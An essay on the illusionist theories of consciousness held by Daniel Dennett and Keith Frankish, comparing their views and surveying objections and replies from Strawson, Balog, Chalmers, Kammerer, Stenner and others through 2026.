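The neuroscientist Michael Graziano holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. In 2016 he objected to calling consciousness an illusion, since attention is real and the model is useful, and preferred "caricature". Frankish replied that illusionists use "illusion" both for the caricature itself, a sketchy inner model that helps people control their own minds, and for people's false belief that they are acquainted with a world of intrinsic inner qualities. He suggested that phenomenal consciousness is "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature".

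For the woman in the street, the caricature is her rough sense of how the postbox affects her, and the theoretical illusion is her belief in a red quale. Frankish compares the caricature to Dennett's user illusion, and Dennett's "theorist's illusion" is the false belief. Both men therefore recognised both kinds of illusion, but they disagreed about how strongly the caricature inclines people towards the belief. The distinction also resolves an apparent conflict over whether the illusion is useful. Dennett said that people benefit from it, while Frankish said that it might be a side effect with no function. Dennett was talking about the caricature, which Frankish also considers useful, and Frankish was talking about the belief in qualia.

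By 2022 Frankish had acknowledged that the word "illusion" has "a downside". Many people think of an illusion as an inner picture made of qualia, and his theory would be circular if the word meant that. He therefore defines the illusion by its effects. To be under the illusion of seeing a postbox is to have all the beliefs, memories and emotions that seeing one would cause. Likewise, to be under the illusion of having qualia is to react in every way as if one were aware of them. Dennett had fewer reservations about the word. When Carroll suggested that Dennett was not calling consciousness an illusion, Dennett answered that he liked the term and that younger people had no trouble with it. Carroll asked whether consciousness was then both real and an illusion, and Dennett said it was.

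### Tactics and method

Frankish said he had been less robust than Dennett only "for tactical reasons", which is believable as far as his conclusions go. He wrote in the same reply that "we don't have phenomenal properties, only representations of them", and he kept the name "illusionism" even though Humphrey warned that it was "bad politics". The two still differed in manner. Dennett told Carroll that the idea of a philosophical zombie was "just an embarrassment". In his 2016 article, Frankish patiently granted that people are zombies in the technical sense, if phenomenal consciousness is all that zombies lack, and then argued that such beings would have an inner life like ours.

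Dennett also warned against fixing the options before the empirical work, and this difference is not just one of tactics. Frankish's article had listed questions on which illusionist theories might differ. One was whether introspection picks up only what a sensory state represents, or also features of the neurons that carry it. Another was whether the brain monitors sensory states continually or merely makes them available for monitoring. Such questions give researchers something to test, but they may divide the mind in the wrong places. Research might show, for instance, that there is no separate monitoring system. Frankish called the warning "wholly salutary", and in 2022 he said that one might develop illusionism without appealing to mental representations at all, though his own sketch still depends on a capacity for monitoring.

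Frankish had the better case on one point of method, against a view close to Dennett's. Mandik recommended that philosophers stop discussing qualia because nobody has defined the term clearly enough, which reminded Frankish of Dennett. Frankish compared the advice to a Bob Newhart sketch in which a psychiatrist keeps telling his patient "Stop it!" People who find qualia obvious need to know why they do. Dennett tried to explain this to them, but he often sounded as if the idea's confusion should have been enough to make them give it up.

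### Real patterns and unreal qualia

After Dennett died in 2024, Frankish wrote in *Daniel Dennett* that some people had called Dennett an eliminativist about belief, consciousness and free will, "but he wasn't". In Frankish's account, Dennett thought that experiences were real, as "real patterns" in the world, and asked people only to give up naive views of them. This seems at first to conflict with Dennett's denial of qualia, which he maintained for decades and in 1988 classed as a form of eliminative materialism. Closer to Truth's *Dennett's Illusionism* describes his theory as illusionist or "even eliminativist" and quotes him: "There are no qualia".

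Dennett's own words support the tribute. He told Carroll that he had been battling eliminativism for decades, and that his motto was "X is real but it's not what you think it is". He also gave a test for whether a pattern is real, asking "Can you make money betting on it?" A real pattern lets someone describe a thing more briefly than by listing every detail, and predict it better than by tossing a coin.

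In Dennett's example, a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. She predicts that two people will arrive within half an hour with a bottle. A Martian who knows the position of every particle can predict the same thing, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the traffic lights. The woman's prediction looks miraculous to the Martian because she used a pattern in what people say and do that the Martian's physics leaves out.

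Experiences pass this test. Anyone who knows that the woman with the letter has seen the postbox can bet that she will cross the road, and that she could later say what colour the postbox was. A quale over and above her reactions fails, because if it changed from red to green and every reaction stayed the same, nobody could win a bet on the difference. Dennett could therefore count experiences among the real patterns and still flatly deny that there are qualia.

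But talk about qualia can also be predictive. If the woman says that the red has a quality beyond words, a listener can safely predict that she will resist a purely neural account of it. By Dennett's test, this seems to make her quale real as well. The illusionist has to answer that the prediction succeeds because of what she believes. Similarly, someone who knows that a man believes in ghosts can predict that he will avoid the churchyard, even if there are no ghosts there. Frankish uses the same comparison in an exchange in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, where he says that phenomenal properties are real only in the way ghosts are, as things people think about.

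Frankish's inclusive sense of "consciousness" covers the states that people describe as having a feel, and leaves open whether they have one. Someone can therefore accept that these states exist and deny that they have phenomenal properties. In 2016 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offered a definition that works in the same way. He gave uncontroversial examples of conscious states and of things that are not conscious, and defined consciousness as the most obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. Frankish welcomed this as a neutral description of what a theory has to explain.

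The comparison with *King Lear* shows how both statements can be true. Lucy, Frankish's theatregoer, watched a real performance that really moved her, although Lear's anguish was fictional. The pattern of reactions corresponds to the performance, and the quale to Lear's anguish. Frankish added in his reply that a pile of sociological reports on parents and children would not have the play's impact. An accurate description of a large area of neural activity might likewise move a person less than the fiction of a pain quale.

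The comparison works less well for the word "feel". Frankish told Sklutová that illusionists do not deny that people find it natural to talk about how their experiences feel. *Are Feels Real?*, an essay on his 2022 papers, objects that he cannot call feels real if illusionism is true, since all such talk would then be in error. He can reply that feels are real if the word means reactions and fictional if it means qualities, but everyday speech doesn't separate the two. The tribute has a similar limit. Dennett was an eliminativist about qualia, though not about consciousness in the inclusive sense, so a realist who uses "consciousness" to mean having qualia would count him as an eliminativist about consciousness. Frankish accepts that this would follow from the realist's definition, but he rejects the definition.

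## Critics who attacked the two together, and the replies, 2016 to 2026

The British philosopher Galen Strawson uses "consciousness" in this realist sense, so he counts Dennett among those who deny that it exists. His essay for The New York Review of Books, *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), attacks Dennett but does not mention Frankish. Dennett replied in a letter, and Strawson's answer lists Frankish among Dennett's backers, alongside the philosophers Jay Garfield and Mark Siderits and the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene.

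### The charge of denial

Strawson calls the denial of consciousness the silliest claim anyone has ever made. In his history of the claim, behaviourist psychologists of the early twentieth century set consciousness aside because introspection gave them nothing they could measure precisely. Some philosophers then turned this rule of method into the doctrine that consciousness is only behaviour and dispositions to behave. Later philosophers concluded that there is no experience, because they held that everything is physical and that experience could not be. Strawson agrees that everything is physical, including experience, which he thinks consists wholly of events in the brain. He argues that physics describes matter only through numbers and equations, so it gives no grounds for saying that matter cannot be conscious.

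Strawson anticipates the reply that these philosophers merely explain consciousness in other terms. He points out that someone could claim consciousness is really just pizza, and conclude that consciousness exists because pizza does. He thinks that identifying consciousness with behaviour likewise preserves only the word.

Dennett did give that reply, writing that of course consciousness exists, but that it "isn't what most people think it is". Strawson had followed Bertrand Russell in holding that people know something fundamental about the nature of experience just by having it. Dennett found this strange, and compared it to some cancer patients' belief that they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. He granted that they know how it seems to them, but said this is not the kind of knowledge to set against medical research. He regarded Russell's claim as the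 first step in a theory, which a rival theory could challenge, and not as something people discover by looking inwards.

In his rejoinder, Strawson cited Dennett's 1993 précis, which had called phenomenal properties an illusion. Strawson argued that if consciousness is only what remains without those properties, a zombie has all of it. He concluded that Dennett could affirm consciousness only by changing what the word means.

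Frankish (2024) takes up this dispute about meaning in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", was a divine affliction, but he accepted that people had seizures. The two sides could disagree about the nature of the disease because they could point to the same cases. Frankish suggests identifying conscious states in the same way. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call pain. Illusionists and phenomenal realists are both talking about that state, and they disagree about whether it has an irreducibly subjective aspect.

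This answers the pizza theory fairly well. Nearly all the cases people point to involve reactions such as wincing and wanting relief, and none involve pizza. Strawson can still insist that he picks out pain by its feel, so that a state without the feel would not be the one he meant, but then his way of picking out pain already assumes the realist theory.

Orly Shenker's *Denialism* (2020) defends Dennett differently. She takes his main claim to be that people's reports are unreliable evidence about their own minds, which is a claim about knowledge and not about what exists. Frankish, by contrast, trusts the reports as a guide to how things seem and denies that anything real matches them. The distinction fits Dennett's arguments about Chase and Sanborn, but not everything he wrote. He said outright that there are no qualia, and Shenker has to hold that he conflated the two positions in 2016.

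### Is an illusion of experience already an experience?

Strawson also argues that illusionism refutes itself, because an illusion of experience would itself be an experience, whereas someone can have an illusion of a tree when no tree is there. In his example, a hypnotist makes a man feel intense pain without harming his body. Strawson says it would be absurd to tell the man that his pain is illusory, because "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain".

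Katalin Balog, a physicalist who believes in qualia, makes the argument more precise in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023), which cites both Dennett and Frankish. She argues that when someone attends to a pain and thinks about how it feels, the thought contains the pain and so cannot occur without it. She compares this with Descartes's point that he could not be deluded about whether he was thinking.

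Dennett rejected the inference from seeming to have an experience to having it. In a 2007 paper that Strawson quotes, he wrote that if materialism is true, "there are no real seemings". In his view, a person judges that an experience has a certain quality, but there is no separate inner appearance for the judgment to describe. Such judgments are about qualia in the way that novels are about their characters. Rabbit Angstrom, the hero of several John Updike novels, can seem like a real person without being one. In his 2018 letter, Dennett added that he had never called conscious experience as a whole an illusion. What he called "a philosopher's illusion" is the idea that consciousness directly acquaints people with special properties.

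Frankish defines the illusion by its effects, which leads him to a similar answer and lets him agree with much of what Strawson says about the hypnotised man. The man cannot take his mind off the pain, is distressed and wants relief. Frankish takes pain to consist of such reactions, so he can accept that the man really is in pain. He denies only that the man also has the private quality he thinks he has.

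François Kammerer, another illusionist, has tried to explain why Strawson's argument is so compelling. He suggests that people have an inborn theory of the mind, according to which a false experience of something affects a person just as a true one would, except that the thing is absent. A false experience of a tree makes sense on this theory, but a false experience of an experience is a contradiction, because being affected just as if one were having an experience would mean having it. Frankish found the proposal promising as an explanation of why people cannot imagine illusionism being true, though he acknowledged that it would not show that illusionism is true.

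Jesse Prinz objected that if the seemings have a feel, qualia exist after all, and if they are beliefs, they are too coarse to account for the detail that people find in experience. Frankish answered that the senses already represent this detail without any feel, and that introspection might use it by representing a phenomenal property "with this kind of content". He admitted that this was hand-waving.

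These answers clear illusionism of contradiction. Chalmers (2018) agrees in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, although he thinks the view is false. He points out that people mistakenly judge that they have detailed visual experience across the whole visual field, and that this judgment need not itself be an experience. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto traces the charge of incoherence to the assumption that appearance and reality are indistinguishable for phenomenal properties, which she calls "No-Gap". Illusionists can reject No-Gap, but Strawson is more certain of it than of any theory, and Dennett's and Frankish's replies don't force him to give it up.

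In *Illusionism's discontent*, her 2016 commentary on Frankish, Balog argued that thoughts about experiences contain those experiences. The commentary mentions Dennett only in passing. Frankish replied that illusionists might accept that these thoughts contain the sensory states they are about. Being part of a thought does not give a sensory state a feel, so Balog needs a further argument that it has one.

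She also asked how people could have a concept of a feel that never existed. People can build the concept of a unicorn from other concepts, but the concept of pain appears to have no parts. Frankish suspected that it does have parts. Patients with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but do not find them distressing, so their concept of pain may lack an emotional component that other people's includes.

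### "We're all zombies"

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett asks whether zombies are possible and answers: "They're not just possible, they're actual. We're all zombies." He added a footnote warning that quoting this out of context would be an act of "desperate intellectual dishonesty". The context is his argument that zimbos, zombies that believe they are conscious, are no different from people. If a zimbo counts as a zombie, then so does everyone, and Dennett took this as a reason to drop the notion of a zombie.

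Strawson quotes the footnote and tries to supply enough context by citing a 2013 podcast in which Dennett called the "extra special something" that distinguishes people from zombies an illusion. He is right about the doctrine, since Dennett did think that people lack whatever zombies lack by definition. He is less fair when he says that a zombie would no more feel pain on losing an arm than Arnold Schwarzenegger's character does in *The Terminator*. That robot carries on as if nothing had happened, but a zombie would scream, panic and beg for help, because it functions exactly as a person does.

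Balog likewise writes that illusionism makes people zombies "in a technical sense", and fears that people who believe it will come to see one another as unfeeling machines. Frankish had conceded in 2016 that people are zombies in that technical sense. But in 2024 he denied that illusionists suggest people are unconscious or should stop talking about what their experiences are like.

### Has anyone ever suffered?

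Strawson wrote that if Dennett is right, no one has ever really suffered, despite disease, famine, torture and genocide, and no one has ever caused anyone else pain. Dennett called this a misrepresentation of his view. He compared Strawson's alarm to the fear of some Christians that society would collapse if people stopped believing in immortal souls, and to Philipp Melanchthon's sixteenth-century wish that a Christian prince would suppress Copernicus's theory. "We can handle the truth, Galen," he wrote. His reply is a reasonable answer to a worry about consequences, but it does not explain what is bad about pain if pain has no intrinsic awfulness.

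Frankish does try to explain why pain is bad. Someone in severe pain has a powerful sense that something is harming part of their body. This sense seizes their attention, disrupts their thoughts and creates an overwhelming desire for relief, and they become anxious and helpless. Frankish thinks the badness of pain lies in these reactions.

Kammerer accepts illusionism but thinks it creates a moral problem. He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in excruciating pain, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect. Most people would say the hour is terrible because of how it feels. Piotr's zombie twin goes through the same brain states without the feel. Kammerer argues that if a feel would make suffering bad, it would be an "amazing coincidence" for the twin's hour to be exactly as bad as Piotr's. Illusionists think everyone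 is in the twin's position, so they will probably have to revise some of their moral beliefs.

Frankish replies that nobody succeeds in imagining two different states. To imagine Piotr's hour, he recalls his own worst pain and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a pattern of reactions, so he has imagined the twin's state and given it a different description. The twin's hour seems less bad only because people picture it as abstract "desires" and "judgments" instead of recalling a real pain.

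Frankish then considers the reverse case, a purely phenomenal pain with none of the usual reactions. Piotr would be calm and comfortable, would not want relief, and would not believe that he was in pain. Frankish cannot imagine how such a state could be excruciating, and he certainly does not find it worse than having all the reactions without the feel.

The first reply depends on illusionism being true, which is a fair assumption against Kammerer but would not persuade Strawson. The reversed example should trouble a realist too. A realist can say that pain is worst when the feel and the reactions occur together, but saying so concedes that the reactions matter in their own right.

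Balog is more concerned with what belief in illusionism would do to people. She imagines "Zombie-Mary", a superintelligent being who sees a road accident and feels no horror or sadness. Balog argues that such a being would know nothing about value, and that if illusionists are right, everyone is like her. But Balog also describes her as a physical duplicate of a normal person, and a duplicate would turn pale and run to help. The example is persuasive mainly because it leads readers to imagine Zombie-Mary without these reactions as well as without qualia.

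Balog also cites a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that the more experience people attribute to a creature, the more they want to avoid harming it. The finding would count against illusionism if illusionists stopped attributing pain to others, but Frankish still does. He thinks only a philosopher would question whether a hurt dog feels pain when it whimpers.

### Roboticists and robots

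Strawson ended his essay by hoping that the denial of consciousness would not convince "some future information technologist or roboticist who has great power over our lives". Balog notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has expressed sympathy for illusionism in an interview. Dennett took Strawson to fear that people would ignore suffering and depersonalise one another, and gave the same answer he gave to the worry about souls.

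Both illusionists had also written about robots. In a 2013 book, Dennett wrote that when he squints "just right", consciousness does seem to be a private glow that any robot would lack, but that he had learned not to trust this hunch. Frankish predicted in 2016 that engineers would soon build humanoid robots that had attention and internal awareness and behaved much like people. He expected people to treat these robots as conscious when dealing with them, but to feel sure they were not conscious when thinking about how they worked. He thought this conflict might lead people to revise or replace the concept of consciousness.

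Frankish's 2024 paper mentions AIs only in passing, with insects and aliens, as beings whose consciousness baffles people. He argues that realism makes this worse by turning the question into one about a hidden fact that no test could reveal. An illusionist would investigate what a creature is sensitive to and how it reacts, to locate it in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. The moral question would then be how to care about the creature, not whether to. A roboticist who accepted this would have reason to study a machine's reactions closely, which is nearly the opposite of what Strawson feared. But Frankish grants that the research would not settle how much weight to give the suffering of other creatures, and a realist will doubt that reactions alone deserve any weight.

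### Complaints about the name

Some of the complaints came from allies. Graziano preferred "caricature" to "illusion", and Humphrey, who had earlier proposed an openly illusionist theory, now called himself a realist or "surrealist". Humphrey argued that sensations represent how people evaluate what is happening to their bodies. In his view, once a sensation represents someone as feeling a certain way, the feel exists, so nobody could experience a feel that "doesn't exist". Frankish replied that Humphrey is still an illusionist if sensations depict real evaluations by means of unreal qualities, but has become a realist if the depicting creates real qualities. He suspected the former. Frankish kept the name "illusionism", at least for the time being, because he thought a milder one would let scientists go on asking bad questions about phenomenal properties. Chalmers, an opponent, had suggested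 the phrase "illusion problem" to him for what Frankish had been calling the "magic problem".

*Sceptical Alternatives*, which discusses both Dennett and Frankish, offers "modest realism" as a clearer alternative. Modest realists affirm the states that people commonly consider qualitative, but think everyone's judgments about them are fallible. Frankish affirms these states too, but he and the modest realist disagree about what needs explaining. The modest realist tries to explain how differences between neural states could constitute qualitative differences between experiences, whereas Frankish thinks there are only apparent qualitative differences to explain.

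Paul Stenner, a psychologist at the Open University, uses the name "illusionist" against Frankish in *‘Trust Me, I’m an Illusionist.’* (2022). He compares Frankish's 2022 interview to a conjuring act and treats Dennett as the leading example of Frankish's tradition. In his account, Frankish astonishes the audience by denying that experience has a private, subjective aspect, then replaces "subjectivity" with "qualia" in parentheses. Stenner considers the remaining claim mundane, because nobody who looks at a blue sky thinks that the blue is a private mental quality. He also accuses Frankish of setting the criteria unfairly, so that only physicalist theories can count as strong.

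Frankish's 2024 paper helps answer the charge of substitution. He now treats irreducible subjectivity as the core of what illusionists deny, and he grants that every organism has a real subjective take on the world, made up of what it responds to and how. His denial is therefore narrower than the one that makes Stenner's audience gasp. He is also denying something people believe, since Strawson, Balog and Chalmers all defend qualia.

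### Chalmers and the feeling of pain

Chalmers took illusionism more seriously than the other realists did. He named Dennett and Frankish as explicit supporters, and said he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. His "meta-problem" is to explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. It is a more neutral version of the illusion problem, because it does not assume those people are wrong.

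Chalmers thinks the best case for illusionism is like the case against UFOs, in that it would explain people's beliefs about consciousness without bringing in consciousness. He replies that leaving something out of an explanation doesn't show that it plays no part. Physicists could explain beliefs about tables by describing only particles, but tables would still cause those beliefs. Similarly, consciousness might be what carries out the brain processes behind people's beliefs about it. He admits that some discomfort remains, because it seems that the same processes could have occurred without consciousness.

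Chalmers agrees with Frankish that only strong illusionism could dissolve the hard problem, because a weak illusionist must still explain why there is anything it is like to have an experience. He argues against strong illusionism in the style of G. E. Moore, who held up his hands as proof of an external world.

1. Pain is something that people do feel from time to time.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever feels it.
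3. Strong illusionism must therefore be wrong.

Chalmers advises illusionists to deny the first premise, that people feel pain, as he says Dennett did in his 1978 paper "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels ...". If illusionists say instead that people feel pain in a functional sense, Chalmers replies that this is not the sense in which people obviously feel pain.

Both men responded in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2019. Dennett endorsed strong illusionism in his title, and Frankish called his paper *The Meta-Problem Is the Problem of Consciousness*, which leaves no further hard problem to solve. Neither man followed Chalmers's advice about pain, Dennett in his 2018 letter or Frankish in his 2024 paper. Frankish says that illusionists do not deny that people feel pain, and so rejects the second premise.

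He seems right to do so. It is obvious to a man with toothache that he is in pain, but much less obvious that his pain is anything more than its effects on him. Chalmers has a better point when he asks how a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be "like this". An account of reactions and judgments seems to him to miss the phenomenon. Frankish had predicted in 2016 that people who learned enough about the brain might come to see their inner lives differently, just as someone who knows how a magic trick works sees a series of manipulations where others see magic. No one has yet reported such a change as a result of learning neuroscience. Chalmers concedes that realists have no satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity either.

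### The concept in 2026

In *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?*, Tim Bayne (2026) asks whether the concept of consciousness belongs in science. Consciousness researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether a baby, a bee or an AI system is conscious. Bayne suggests that the word may group things that have little in common, or separate things that belong together, though he allows that it may turn out to be a good scientific term.

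He cites a 1988 paper in which the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". Her claim bears on whether belief in qualia comes from introspection, as Frankish thinks, or mainly from theory, as Dennett thought. Bayne cautions that the missing word doesn't settle the question, since these languages had no word for quarks either. But physicists had to discover quarks, whereas realists hold that anyone who attends to a pain is directly aware of a quale. If the realists are right, it is a little surprising that so many people never had a word for qualia.
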